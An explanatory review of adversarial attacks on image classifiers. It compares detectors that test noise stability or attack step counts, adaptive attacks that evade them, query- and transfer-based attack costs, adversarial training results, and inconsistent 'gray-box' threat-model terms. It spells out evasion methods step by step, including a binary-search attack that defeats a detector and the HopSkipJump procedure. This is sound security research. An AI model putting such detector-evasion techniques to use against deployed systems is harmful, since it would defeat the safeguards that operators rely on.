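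The step count did best on the kind of attack that the Fourier detector mostly missed in Lorenz and colleagues' tests. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, its AUC was 0.998 against Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 0.71 against the fast gradient sign method. The classifier in those experiments was right on only 80.3% of test images, and many natural images were also easy to attack. With another classifier and other attack settings, the AUCs were 0.92 and 0.90 respectively, so the step count's advantage against minimal changes depends on the model and the attack settings.

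An attacker can make the second attack harder by raising the confidence margin $\kappa$, which forces the wrong class to lead by more. Zhao and colleagues measured what that costs in distortion:

| Margin $\kappa$ | MNIST, L2 distortion | MNIST, steps needed | CIFAR-10, L2 distortion | CIFAR-10, steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 10.4 | 0.52 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 20.3 | 0.67 | 17.2 |
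| 6 | 2.32 | 31.3 | 0.82 | 24.5 |

At $\kappa=0$, a single step usually undoes the attack. On MNIST, each additional unit of $\kappa$ adds about five steps and 0.1 of distortion. If that trend continued, the average adversarial digit would reach a threshold of 122 steps at a $\kappa$ of about 23, with a distortion of about 4.1, or 2.4 times the minimum. This estimate is rough because the threshold comes from a different MNIST model.

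The added distortion gives other detectors more to find. To show this, Zhao and colleagues paired the step count with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce natural images, which flags any input that it reproduces badly. They took it from MagNet, a defense that combines such detectors with a second autoencoder that cleans up inputs. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST with $\kappa$ from 0 to 20:

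| Margin $\kappa$ | Evade the autoencoder | Evade the step count | Evade both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | about 3% | 0% |

The step count caught every example up to a margin of $\kappa=15$ and missed a few at 20, while the autoencoder's detection rate rose from 79% to 100% as the margin increased. No example evaded both detectors at any tested margin. The perturbation was about twice as large at $\kappa=20$ as at 0, so the larger margin that helped a few examples evade the step count also made them easier for the autoencoder to detect.

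But this attacker controlled only $\kappa$. The attack did not try to lower the autoencoder's error or search for large changes that an autoencoder reproduces well. Zhao and colleagues considered an attacker who optimizes the step count directly, but dismissed the idea as infeasible because the count has no usable gradient and an attack without gradients would have to run the whole detector at every iteration. They assumed that an attacker needs to optimize the count, but finding one point that passes may be enough.

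### Stable under noise, yet close to a boundary

High-margin attacks pass a noise test because their inputs lie deep inside the wrong class. Yu and colleagues therefore added a test for inputs that lie too deep. Like Zhao and colleagues, they counted the steps a second attack needs, but they rejected an input when the count was too high. They argued that large natural images are close to a decision boundary yet stable under noise, and that an attacker would struggle to imitate both properties at once.

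The two properties are compatible when an image has many values. In a 224×224 color image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total L2 size of about 39, but it moves the image by only about 0.1 in any one direction. An attack that shifts every value by 0.005 has an L2 size of 1.9, and if the boundary is flat and responds equally to every value, the whole shift can be directed toward it. Noise would push an image 0.5 from that boundary across it about three times in ten million, while a single attack step would be enough to cross it.

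Their detector applies three tests to each input:

- **Noise.** Add Gaussian noise and measure the total change in the class probabilities. Reject the input if the change is too large.
- **Steps to a chosen class.** Attack the input toward a chosen other class and reject it if this takes too many steps.
- **Steps to any other class.** Attack the input toward whichever other class is easiest and again reject it if this takes too many steps.

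The detector caught 97.6% of projected gradient descent attacks on ImageNet, at a 5% false positive rate, when the attacker was unaware of the detector and had a perturbation budget of 0.03. With a budget of 0.1, it caught 89.6%, and detection of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell further, from 98.1% to 57.0%. Yu and colleagues call this attacker "gray-box" because it knows the classifier but not the detector. Others use the term for an attacker who knows the detector's design but not its trained parameters.

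They also designed an attack for someone who knows everything about the detector. It minimizes a sum of four terms. One rewards misclassification, one rewards stability under noise, and two reward an image whose label changes after a single attack step. The attack relies on approximations because the step count has no useful gradient. The results below are for projected gradient descent on ImageNet with a budget of 0.1, at a 20% false positive rate. The learning rate sets how far the attacker's optimizer moves at each iteration.

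| Attacker's learning rate | Caught by noise test alone | Caught by steps to a chosen class alone | Caught by the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attacker got better at passing the noise test, the step test caught more of its inputs, which is the purpose of the two-sided design. Detection was 49% in the worst case, while feature squeezing caught almost nothing. Worst-case detection rose to 57% with the smaller budget of 0.03, so this attacker too was easier to catch when it had to make smaller changes.

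The detector was weak even on these figures, because flagging images at random would catch 20% of attacks at the same false positive rate. It also took about five seconds per natural image. On CIFAR-10 the worst case was 37%, and Yu and colleagues advised against using the detector on such data. Their CIFAR-10 model tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet model, and natural images with fewer values tend to lie farther from a boundary.

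Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke the detector completely in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They doubted that any optimizer could lower four competing terms at once, and suspected that the misclassification term had outweighed the others. They also found that the code left out the sign operation that projected gradient descent normally applies to the gradient. Without it, the length of a step depends on the size of the gradient, which can be near 1 when two classes are almost tied and below 0.00001 when the classifier is confident. The detector's own step count had the same flaw, so it measured distance poorly. They thought the detector would probably have worked better with the standard method.

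Their attack has no combined objective at all:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent to get an image $x'$ deep inside a wrong class.
2. Blend it with the original image $x$, giving $x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x$, and run the detector's tests on the blend.
3. If the blend is stable under noise but too far from a boundary, move it toward the original. If it is close enough but unstable, move it back toward $x'$. Halve the remaining interval each time.
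4. If the blend fails both tests, make a new $x'$ and start again.

This brought the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, under the limits set by Yu and colleagues, and the detector caught none of the images. The binary search only requires running the detector and seeing which test fails, so the missing gradient gave no protection. The same objection applies to Zhao and colleagues' claim that attacking their step count is infeasible, though nobody in this exchange ran such a search against their detector.

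The flat-boundary example explains why the supposed conflict did not hold. An image 0.5 past the boundary passes both tests for the same reasons as one 0.5 in front of it. Moving the image there takes an extra 0.0013 per value, about a third of one brightness step. Real adversarial regions are often small pockets, and noise can push an image out of them in many directions, so an attacker may have to move the image farther or try again from another starting point. But experiments by Tramèr and colleagues show that suitable points exist for nearly every image at these budgets.

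### What combining the two kinds of signal achieves

A detector can also combine instability and excess confidence in a single score. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's *The Odds are Odd* (2019) compares the classifier's logits with and without noise. If $y$ is the predicted class and $i$ another class, Tramèr and colleagues split its score into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[Z(x+\eta)_i-Z(x+\eta)_y\right]}_{\text{instability}}+\underbrace{Z(x)_y-Z(x)_i}_{\text{confidence}},$$

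where $\eta$ is random noise and $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ the average over it. A minimum-distortion attack scores high on instability. Projected gradient descent, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, scores high on confidence. The detector thus catches standard attacks of both types, and its designers claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

Natural images lie between those extremes, and an attacker can make adversarial inputs that do too. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed an input until its logits nearly matched those of a natural image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the inputs, or 10% when it used ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged its gradients over random noise, detection fell to 0%, which is below the false positive rate. Standard attacks put adversarial examples in an unusual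 position, but an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the same opposite trends as the attacker's budget changes. Its detector combines two scores. The recovery score uses small networks, trained on natural images, to reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last one, and rises when the reconstruction fails badly at a few layers. The instability score applies slight learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the classifier's output with the change in its internal features. The paper tests the detector on CIFAR-10 against four standard attacks, none of which took the detector into account, at budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. As the budget grew, the recovery score generally detected attacks better and the instability score often detected them less well, with some variation between attacks.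 The combined score's performance changed more smoothly than that of either score alone.

A combined detector therefore covers a wider range of budgets and margins than its parts, so an unaware attacker cannot expect to escape it just by choosing a smaller or larger perturbation. However, combining detectors can produce more false positives. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of natural images, a detector that flags an image when either one does will wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, unless the defender loosens both thresholds.

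An attacker who knows about the detector must fool it as well as the classifier, which is harder but often possible. Yun and colleagues took images that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack and measured the share that the classifier still got right or the detector flagged afterward. At a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, this share was 33.7% under an attack designed to fool both. It was about 17% when either of the detector's two scores was removed. A more direct attack on the combined score reduced the share from 33.7% to between 20.7% and 23.4%.

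The gradients may explain why the combination isn't more robust. On 1,000 successfully attacked images, the changes that would lower the recovery score strongly opposed the changes that cause misclassification, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). The median cosine between the gradients of the recovery and instability scores was −0.05, which is nearly perpendicular, so lowering one score typically did little to raise the other. Two detectors can therefore show opposite trends as the budget grows without forcing a trade-off on an attacker who optimizes against both.

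Instability tests may benefit more from a classifier that is itself hard to attack, because the perturbation limit then leaves little room to push an example well past the decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained classifier and an L2 limit of 1.6. Without a detector, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at $\kappa=0$, on 21% at $\kappa=10$ and on none from $\kappa=15$ upward. The step count detected all of the examples at $\kappa=0$, and with both defenses the attack never succeeded on more than 3% of images. Yun and colleagues reported that adversarial training raised protection against their direct attack to more than 93%, again at a 5% false positive rate.

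Tramèr and colleagues give some independent reason to expect a benefit. They noted that matching another image's logits is hard on adversarially trained models, and that their attack on *The Odds are Odd* would probably fail there. They left open whether a better attack would succeed. However, the figures above come from attacks that the detectors' own designers devised. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses, nearly all of which had passed their designers' adaptive tests, and found all thirteen weaker than claimed.

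## What a smaller perturbation costs the attacker

The other half of the argument holds that smaller perturbations take more effort to produce. A linear classifier shows where that effort comes from. Suppose the classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and switches labels when the score crosses zero. Its boundary is flat, and the nearest point on it lies straight along the direction of $w$, at an L2 distance of

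$$m=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The minimum distortion $m$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An attacker limited to perturbations smaller than $m$ cannot change the label with any amount of computation or any number of queries.

Whether a perturbation larger than $m$ succeeds depends on its direction. If a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ has cosine $c$ with the shortest path to the boundary, it moves the image only $c\epsilon$ toward the boundary, so it works only if $c\epsilon$ exceeds $m$. When $\epsilon$ is only slightly larger than $m$, almost no directions work.

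An attacker who knows nothing about $w$ can try random directions. With $n$ values in the image, the cosine between a random direction and the shortest path is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The chance of success is therefore about $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,m/\epsilon)$. For a 32×32 color image, $n$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt n$ is 55.4:

| Budget, as a multiple of the minimum distortion | Chance that a random direction works | Average number of tries |
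|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 7 or 8 |
| 20 | 0.0028 | about 360 |
| 10 | 0.000000014 | about 70 million |

At twice the minimum, the chance is below $10^{-190}$. So for an attacker who guesses at random, a smaller budget is enormously more expensive.

An attacker who knows the parameters doesn't need this search, because the gradient of a linear score is $w$ itself. One calculation gives the best direction, and the attacker can stop just past the boundary. A larger budget would not reduce this attacker's work. Even an attacker who can only read the scores could recover $w$ with 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each value changed on its own.

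An attacker whose direction is only partly right can still succeed with more distortion. If the boundary is flat and the attacker's direction has a cosine of $c$ with the shortest path to it, the image crosses at a distance of $m/c$, where $m$ is the minimum distortion. A cosine of 0.5 therefore requires twice the minimum. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so even the exact gradient at the original image is an imperfect guide to the nearest boundary point.

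### Computation

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, compared attacks that try to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which a gradient attack worked, using either one step or ten, and they also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack. These are the results for L2:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 distortion | ImageNet success | ImageNet distortion |
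|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 42.8% | 1.16 | 1% | 6.82 |
| Ten gradient steps | 100% | 0.49 | 100% | 2.36 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.39 | 100% | 0.71 |

The one-step attack almost always failed on ImageNet, even though the search allowed L2 distortions up to 10, because a bigger budget doesn't help much when the attacker keeps moving in the wrong direction. The ten-step attack worked, but trying 1,000 budgets took 10,000 gradient calculations per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 9,000 and found much smaller changes, so in this comparison the smaller perturbation did not take more computation.

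The first large comparisons of attacks could not establish how much more effort a smaller perturbation takes. The 2019 platform DEEPSEC tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) criticized it for using one arbitrary budget and noted that others had heavily criticized flaws in its code. They compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image.

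Their optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest known perturbations. For each attack, they plot the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. A better attack makes accuracy fall at smaller budgets, which leaves less area under the curve. They compare this area with the area for a hypothetical attack that uses, for each image, the smallest perturbation any tested attack found. A score of 100% means the attack matched the hypothetical one on every image.

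The table shows averages over five CIFAR-10 models. Fast gradient is the L2 version of the fast gradient sign method. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. DDN and PDPGD minimize distortion directly. The run times come from one shared computing cluster and are useful only for comparing the attacks with one another.

| Norm | Attack | Optimality | Gradient calculations | Run time |
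|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Fast gradient | 37.9% | 20 | 28 s |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 998 | 278 s |
| L2 | APGD | 92.9% | 755 | 709 s |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 62.9% | 20 | 8 s |
| L-infinity | PDPGD | 90.8% | 992 | 285 s |
| L-infinity | APGD | 97.5% | 755 | 712 s |

The one-step attacks needed 20 gradient calculations because the benchmark searched for the smallest budget at which they worked. Getting close to the minimum perturbation took about 40 to 50 times as many calculations and 10 to 90 times the run time. This is partly because an attack needs finer steps near the decision boundary, where a large step overshoots. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

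These ratios are large, but a thousand gradient calculations for one image is a small job for a single graphics processor. The extra computation would matter mainly to someone who attacks millions of images.

Spending more computation does not guarantee a smaller perturbation. The L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for 2,314 seconds and scored only 62.5%, although the benchmark's limit on passes cut its usual search short. Differences between software packages could matter even more. On ImageNet under L2, one implementation of APGD scored 95.9% and the original code scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different loss functions. An attacker who picks the weaker package may conclude that small perturbations are hard to find, but the better package is free and the benchmark's results are public.

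### Queries

An attacker who cannot compute gradients has to estimate them from the system's outputs. This is hardest when the system returns only the final label. Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so the attacker learns nothing from most queries near the original image.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, gets around this by working at the boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. It starts with a large perturbation and makes it smaller:

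1. Find any image with a wrong label. The attack either mixes random noise into the original until the label changes or, if the attacker wants a particular label, starts with a photograph from that class.
2. Draw a line from this image to the original and use binary search to find where the label changes. Stop just on the wrong side.
3. Make many copies of this boundary image, add a different tiny random change to each, and query them all. Average the random changes, with a plus sign for those that keep the wrong label and a minus sign for those that lose it. The average points roughly along the gradient, away from the boundary and into the wrong class.
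4. Move the image in that direction, halving the step if the result loses the wrong label. Then return to step 2, which pulls the image back toward the original and usually reaches a closer part of the boundary.

The binary search has to be precise. Suppose the image lies a distance $h$ inside the wrong class and the random changes have size $r$. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright use a bound on the chance that one of these changes crosses a flat boundary:

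$$\frac{2}{k}e^{-k^2/2},\qquad k=\sqrt{n-2}\,\frac{h}{r}.$$

The linear example shows the same effect. If $h$ is a tenth of $r$ in a 32×32 color image, the bound is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, so practically every copy gets the same label and the queries are wasted.

The linear classifier also shows how the number of queries affects distortion. Take a point exactly on a flat boundary and average $B$ random unit vectors with signs, as in step 3. The part of the average that lies along the true gradient has length $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, while the random remainder has length of about $1/\sqrt B$. Moving the original image in the estimated direction then reaches the boundary at a distance of

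$$\frac{m}{c}\approx m\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi n}{2B}}.$$

For an input of 3,072 values, the perturbation is 7.0 times the minimum distortion with 100 queries, 2.4 times with 1,000 and 1.1 times with 20,000. Going from 2.4 to 1.1 times the minimum therefore takes 20 times as many queries. Random guessing took about 70 million tries at ten times the minimum, so aiming queries at the decision boundary avoids nearly all of them.

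Real boundaries curve, so HopSkipJump has to estimate the direction again after each move. It uses 100 random changes in the first round and $100\sqrt t$ in round $t$. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured the median L2 distortion it reached on undefended networks:

| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
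| CIFAR-10, a chosen label | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, a chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, an L2 distortion of 9.75 typically changes each value by about 6 brightness steps, and a distortion of 0.84 by about half a step. If any wrong label will do, an attacker needs only a twentieth as many queries for the larger distortion as for the smaller one. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, the typical change was still about 7 steps after 20,000 queries.

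Attackers who know the parameters get smaller perturbations without querying the target system. For a chosen label on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to reach a distortion comparable to the 0.33 average of Carlini and Wagner's attack. On ImageNet, it could not match that attack's 0.96 within 25,000 queries.

Published query counts can fall as attacks improve. The older Boundary Attack, which proposes random moves and discards any that stop the model from giving the wrong label, reached a median distortion of 0.27 after 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump reached 0.21 after 5,000 because it also uses information from the moves that fail.

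How much the queries matter depends on the system. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright noted that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes. The wait would be a minor nuisance, but sending thousands of near-identical images may get the attacker noticed.

### Transfer

An attacker can avoid these queries by computing gradients on a surrogate. The surrogate's gradient only partly agrees with the target's, so the attacker again moves in an imperfect direction. Suppose both models have flat boundaries at a distance $m$ from the image, and the cosine between their gradients is $c$. A minimum-distortion example for the surrogate covers only a fraction $c$ of the distance to the target's boundary. To fool the target, the attacker must move a distance $m/c$ in the same direction, which is farther than the distance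 $m$ needed to fool the surrogate.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues measured this on MNIST by making adversarial digits on an undefended network and testing them on one trained with defensive distillation. The table shows results for a randomly chosen wrong label at different confidence margins $\kappa$. The distortion is the average L2 over the digits that transferred.

| Margin $\kappa$ | Carlini and Wagner, transfer success | Distortion | EAD, transfer success | Distortion |
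|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

EAD, the attack that the paper introduced, adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective, which favors changes to fewer pixels.

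At $\kappa=0$, almost no digits transferred, and the few that did were unusually easy. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every digit on the source network with an average distortion of 1.97. Its best transfer rate required a distortion of 4.98, about two and a half times as much. A distortion of 4.98 is equivalent to turning 25 black pixels white in a 28×28 digit.

A multi-step gradient attack transferred to a second network less than 2% of the time. Chen, Sharma and colleagues attributed this to its lack of a margin setting. They had also given it the smallest perturbation budget that worked on the source network, which left little margin for the second network.

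Raising the margin $\kappa$ helped only up to a point. The researchers explained that when $\kappa$ is large, the optimizer may fail to find an example with the required margin even on the source network. The success of Carlini and Wagner's attack also depended on the choice of label, with transfer reaching 100% for the easiest wrong label but never more than 30.5% for the hardest.

The attacker can therefore accept either more distortion or more failures. At a margin of $\kappa=20$, the attack worked on a little under half of the digits, so an attacker who could submit several different digits would need two or three tries on average. An attacker with only one try would want a margin of 40 or 50, even though the change is easier to see.

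### Models that resist small changes

Gradients cannot help an attacker whose budget is below the minimum distortion, and adversarial training tries to raise that minimum. During training, the developer attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts its parameters to do better on the attacked images. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

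The inner maximization is the attacker's problem under a fixed limit on perturbation size, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images it produces. This training pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, and from new images too if the effect generalizes.

A weak version of adversarial training raises the minimum distortion only slightly. Chen, Sharma and colleagues added 9,000 adversarial digits to MNIST's training set and retrained a network once. The average distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack rose by a quarter, from 1.97 to 2.47, and the attack still succeeded every time.

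Attacking the model throughout training works much better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. These were its results in April 2026:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

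A perturbation smaller than 8/255 was enough to fool the ordinary model on every test image it had classified correctly. For the best entry, no attack in the evaluation found a successful perturbation of that size on 73.71% of the test images. Larger perturbations can still work on those images, and a better attack might find smaller ones that do. The second-ranked model, for example, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but another attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

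The best entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they studied how robustness depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They trained their model on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset. They still described the problem as unsolved, because the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is close to 100%.

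An attacker who knows a model's parameters and can choose among images can still fool even a robust model. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the best entry misclassifies 26% of test images, including the 6% it misclassifies without any attack. The attacker could test images on a private copy, where nobody else would see the failures, and would find a suitable one after about four tries on average. If the attacker must alter one particular image, there may be no perturbation within the budget that works.

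Attacks on robust models succeed much more often with more distortion. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks of a smaller type on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* gives 24% at 8/255 and 4% at 32/255.

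Adversarial training raises the distortion an attacker needs much more than it raises the computation. Four of the five CIFAR-10 models in AttackBench had defenses, but APGD and DDN still succeeded on every image within the same limit on passes because the benchmark did not limit distortion.

Adversarial training also tends to make models less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same architecture. Their average accuracy under attack was 46.7%, at a perturbation budget of only 4/255. An operator who expects attacks to be rare may therefore prefer an ordinary model, for which small adversarial perturbations remain easy to find.

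### When small changes are nearly free

An attacker who knows the parameters of an undefended model gives up little by using a smaller perturbation. Even at a budget of 1/255, Lorenz and colleagues' attacks almost always fooled an undefended network. Finding such small changes takes some extra computation, but no queries to the target and no failed submissions.

Adding a second limit on the perturbation reduces this attacker's success only slightly. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) started with attacks that had an L1 budget, which limits the total change but lets an attacker concentrate it in a few values. They then also capped the change to each value. They tested three attacks on six combinations of undefended model and dataset, and looked for the tightest cap in each of the 18 pairings that preserved at least 95% of the attack's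 original success.

A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in every pairing. The chosen caps reduced the largest change to any value by a median of 80%, and the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. One attack on an ImageNet model succeeded 89% of the time without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255.

The attacker has to include the cap in the search from the start. Clipping a finished perturbation removes part of the change without making up for it elsewhere, and Shirian and colleagues found that this could lower the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with searching under the cap. Adversarially trained models varied more in how well they withstood capped attacks.

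Small perturbations are much harder to make for attackers who lack gradients, face a robust model or rely on transfer. Without gradients, getting close to the smallest perturbation that works takes thousands of queries. Against a robust model, a given image may have no small perturbation that works. An attacker who relies on transfer has to use more distortion or accept more failures. A detector may also increase the distortion an attacker needs, even on a model that would otherwise be easy to fool.

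## What a gray-box attacker knows, and when an attack is adaptive

How much extra distortion an attacker needs to evade a detector depends on what the attacker knows about it and whether they account for it in the attack. These two factors can vary independently, though papers often cover both with a single label such as "gray-box". An attacker with a complete description of a detector can still run a standard attack on the classifier alone. Someone who knows nothing about the detector might guess that it tests stability under noise and raise the confidence margin $\kappa$ as a precaution.

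Suppose the system has a classifier $f$ and a detector $D_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the detector's trained parameters. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an adaptive attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \Pr_{\phi}\left[f(x+\delta)\ne y\ \text{ and }\ D_\phi\text{ accepts }x+\delta\right].$$

The probability is over whatever the attacker doesn't know. A white-box attacker knows $\phi$, so a given change either works or fails, unless the detector makes random choices. A gray-box attacker knows how the defender built and trained the detector but not which $\phi$ the training produced, so they need a change that gets past most of the detectors this training could produce. An unaware attacker leaves out the condition on $D_\phi$.

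*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says an adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the details of a defense and tries to disprove the defense's claims. Running strong published attacks with their default settings isn't adaptive, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defenses. An attacker can also adapt without optimization. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defenses for language models that look up documents, reports a defense that an attacker can evade just by reading its specification.

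### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) lists what an attacker might know: the training data, the features the classifier uses, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and feedback such as the labels the model returns. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) writes the first four as $(\mathcal D,\mathcal X,f,w)$ and puts a hat on anything the attacker knows only in part. An attacker who has similar data and trains their own copy of the model would be $(\hat{\mathcal D},\mathcal X,f,\hat w)$.

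Both lists describe a single model. Once a defender adds a detector, the attacker may know more about one model than the other. For example, the attacker may have the classifier's parameters but know only the detector's design. Because the design includes the training method, the attacker can use it to build a copy of the detector, which would be unnecessary if the attacker had the detector's parameters.

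The term "defense parameters" is ambiguous. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) uses it for settings, such as the four JPEG quality levels that SHIELD, a defense based on image compression, applies to its inputs. It lists the networks' trained weights separately. Other papers use the term for the weights.

An attacker's access to a defense's data can matter as much as access to its weights. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) classifies an image by finding the most similar pictures in a database of up to 50 billion. An attacker might have the network's weights but not that database.

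Some secrets are random choices. A seed sets a network's starting weights, so training with different seeds gives different parameters. A key selects one of many versions of a defense, and some defenses make a new random choice for every input.

Attackers also differ in how they can use the system, which may return class probabilities, a label or only a rejection. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studies defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before it is classified. Its gray-box attacker can run the defense on any image but cannot compute gradients through it. In one of the attacks, the attacker trains a second network to imitate the defense and uses that network's gradients instead.

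Sometimes an attacker's role gives them knowledge of the detector. Some detectors of AI-generated images check how well an image generator's autoencoder can reproduce a picture. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that whoever generated the picture already has that autoencoder, even if they don't know which others the defender uses. The paper concludes that the usual white-box and black-box definitions don't fit this case.

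### One label, several attackers

The gray-box attacker in the formula above matches the one *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) defines. This attacker knows the classifier completely, along with the defense's structure, hyperparameters, training set and number of training epochs, and lacks only the defense's trained parameters.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied nearly the same attacker, who also lacks the exact training data, but they called this "limited knowledge" and the attack "black-box". They credited their three levels of knowledge (zero, limited and perfect) to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper has only the last two. In that paper, the limited-knowledge attacker has no access to the trained classifier.

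"Zero knowledge" also has two meanings. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know about the detector. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) uses the term for an attacker who knows nothing about the model but can query it.

Gray-box definitions that involve a secret key mostly resemble Meng's. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) shuffle an image's pixels in a secret order before classifying it. Their gray-box attacker knows the architecture and the data and sees the output labels, but doesn't have the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also withholds a key from the attacker, but calls some of its attacks white-box.

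Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, give each class a secret random code and flag images whose output matches no code. They assume the attacker knows this algorithm, but in their detection tests they made the adversarial images on the undefended network, so the attack never used that knowledge.

Some definitions of "gray-box" assume that the attacker is unaware of the defense. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021), whose detector reconstructs an image from the classifier's internal features, defines a gray-box attacker as one who knows the classifier but not that a defense exists. It uses "white-box" and "adaptive" for the same attacker, which leaves no term for someone who adapts with partial knowledge. SHIELD's original gray-box attacker knew only the architecture of SHIELD's networks. Cornelius and colleagues added two stronger gray-box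 attackers who know the defense, one with the weights of some of the networks and one with none.

Dubey and colleagues use two definitions of a gray-box attacker in the same paper. They first define it as an attacker who has no direct access to the model but may know its training data or model family. In their experiments, the gray-box attacker has the exact classifier but does not know about the defense.

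| Source and term | Classifier's parameters | Defense's design | Defense's parameters or key | Attack built around the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng, gray-box | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carlini and Wagner, limited knowledge | Yes, if the detector is a separate model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biggio and colleagues, limited knowledge | No | Yes (the classifier is the defense) | No | Yes |
| Taran and colleagues, gray-box | Architecture only | Yes | No | Not specified |
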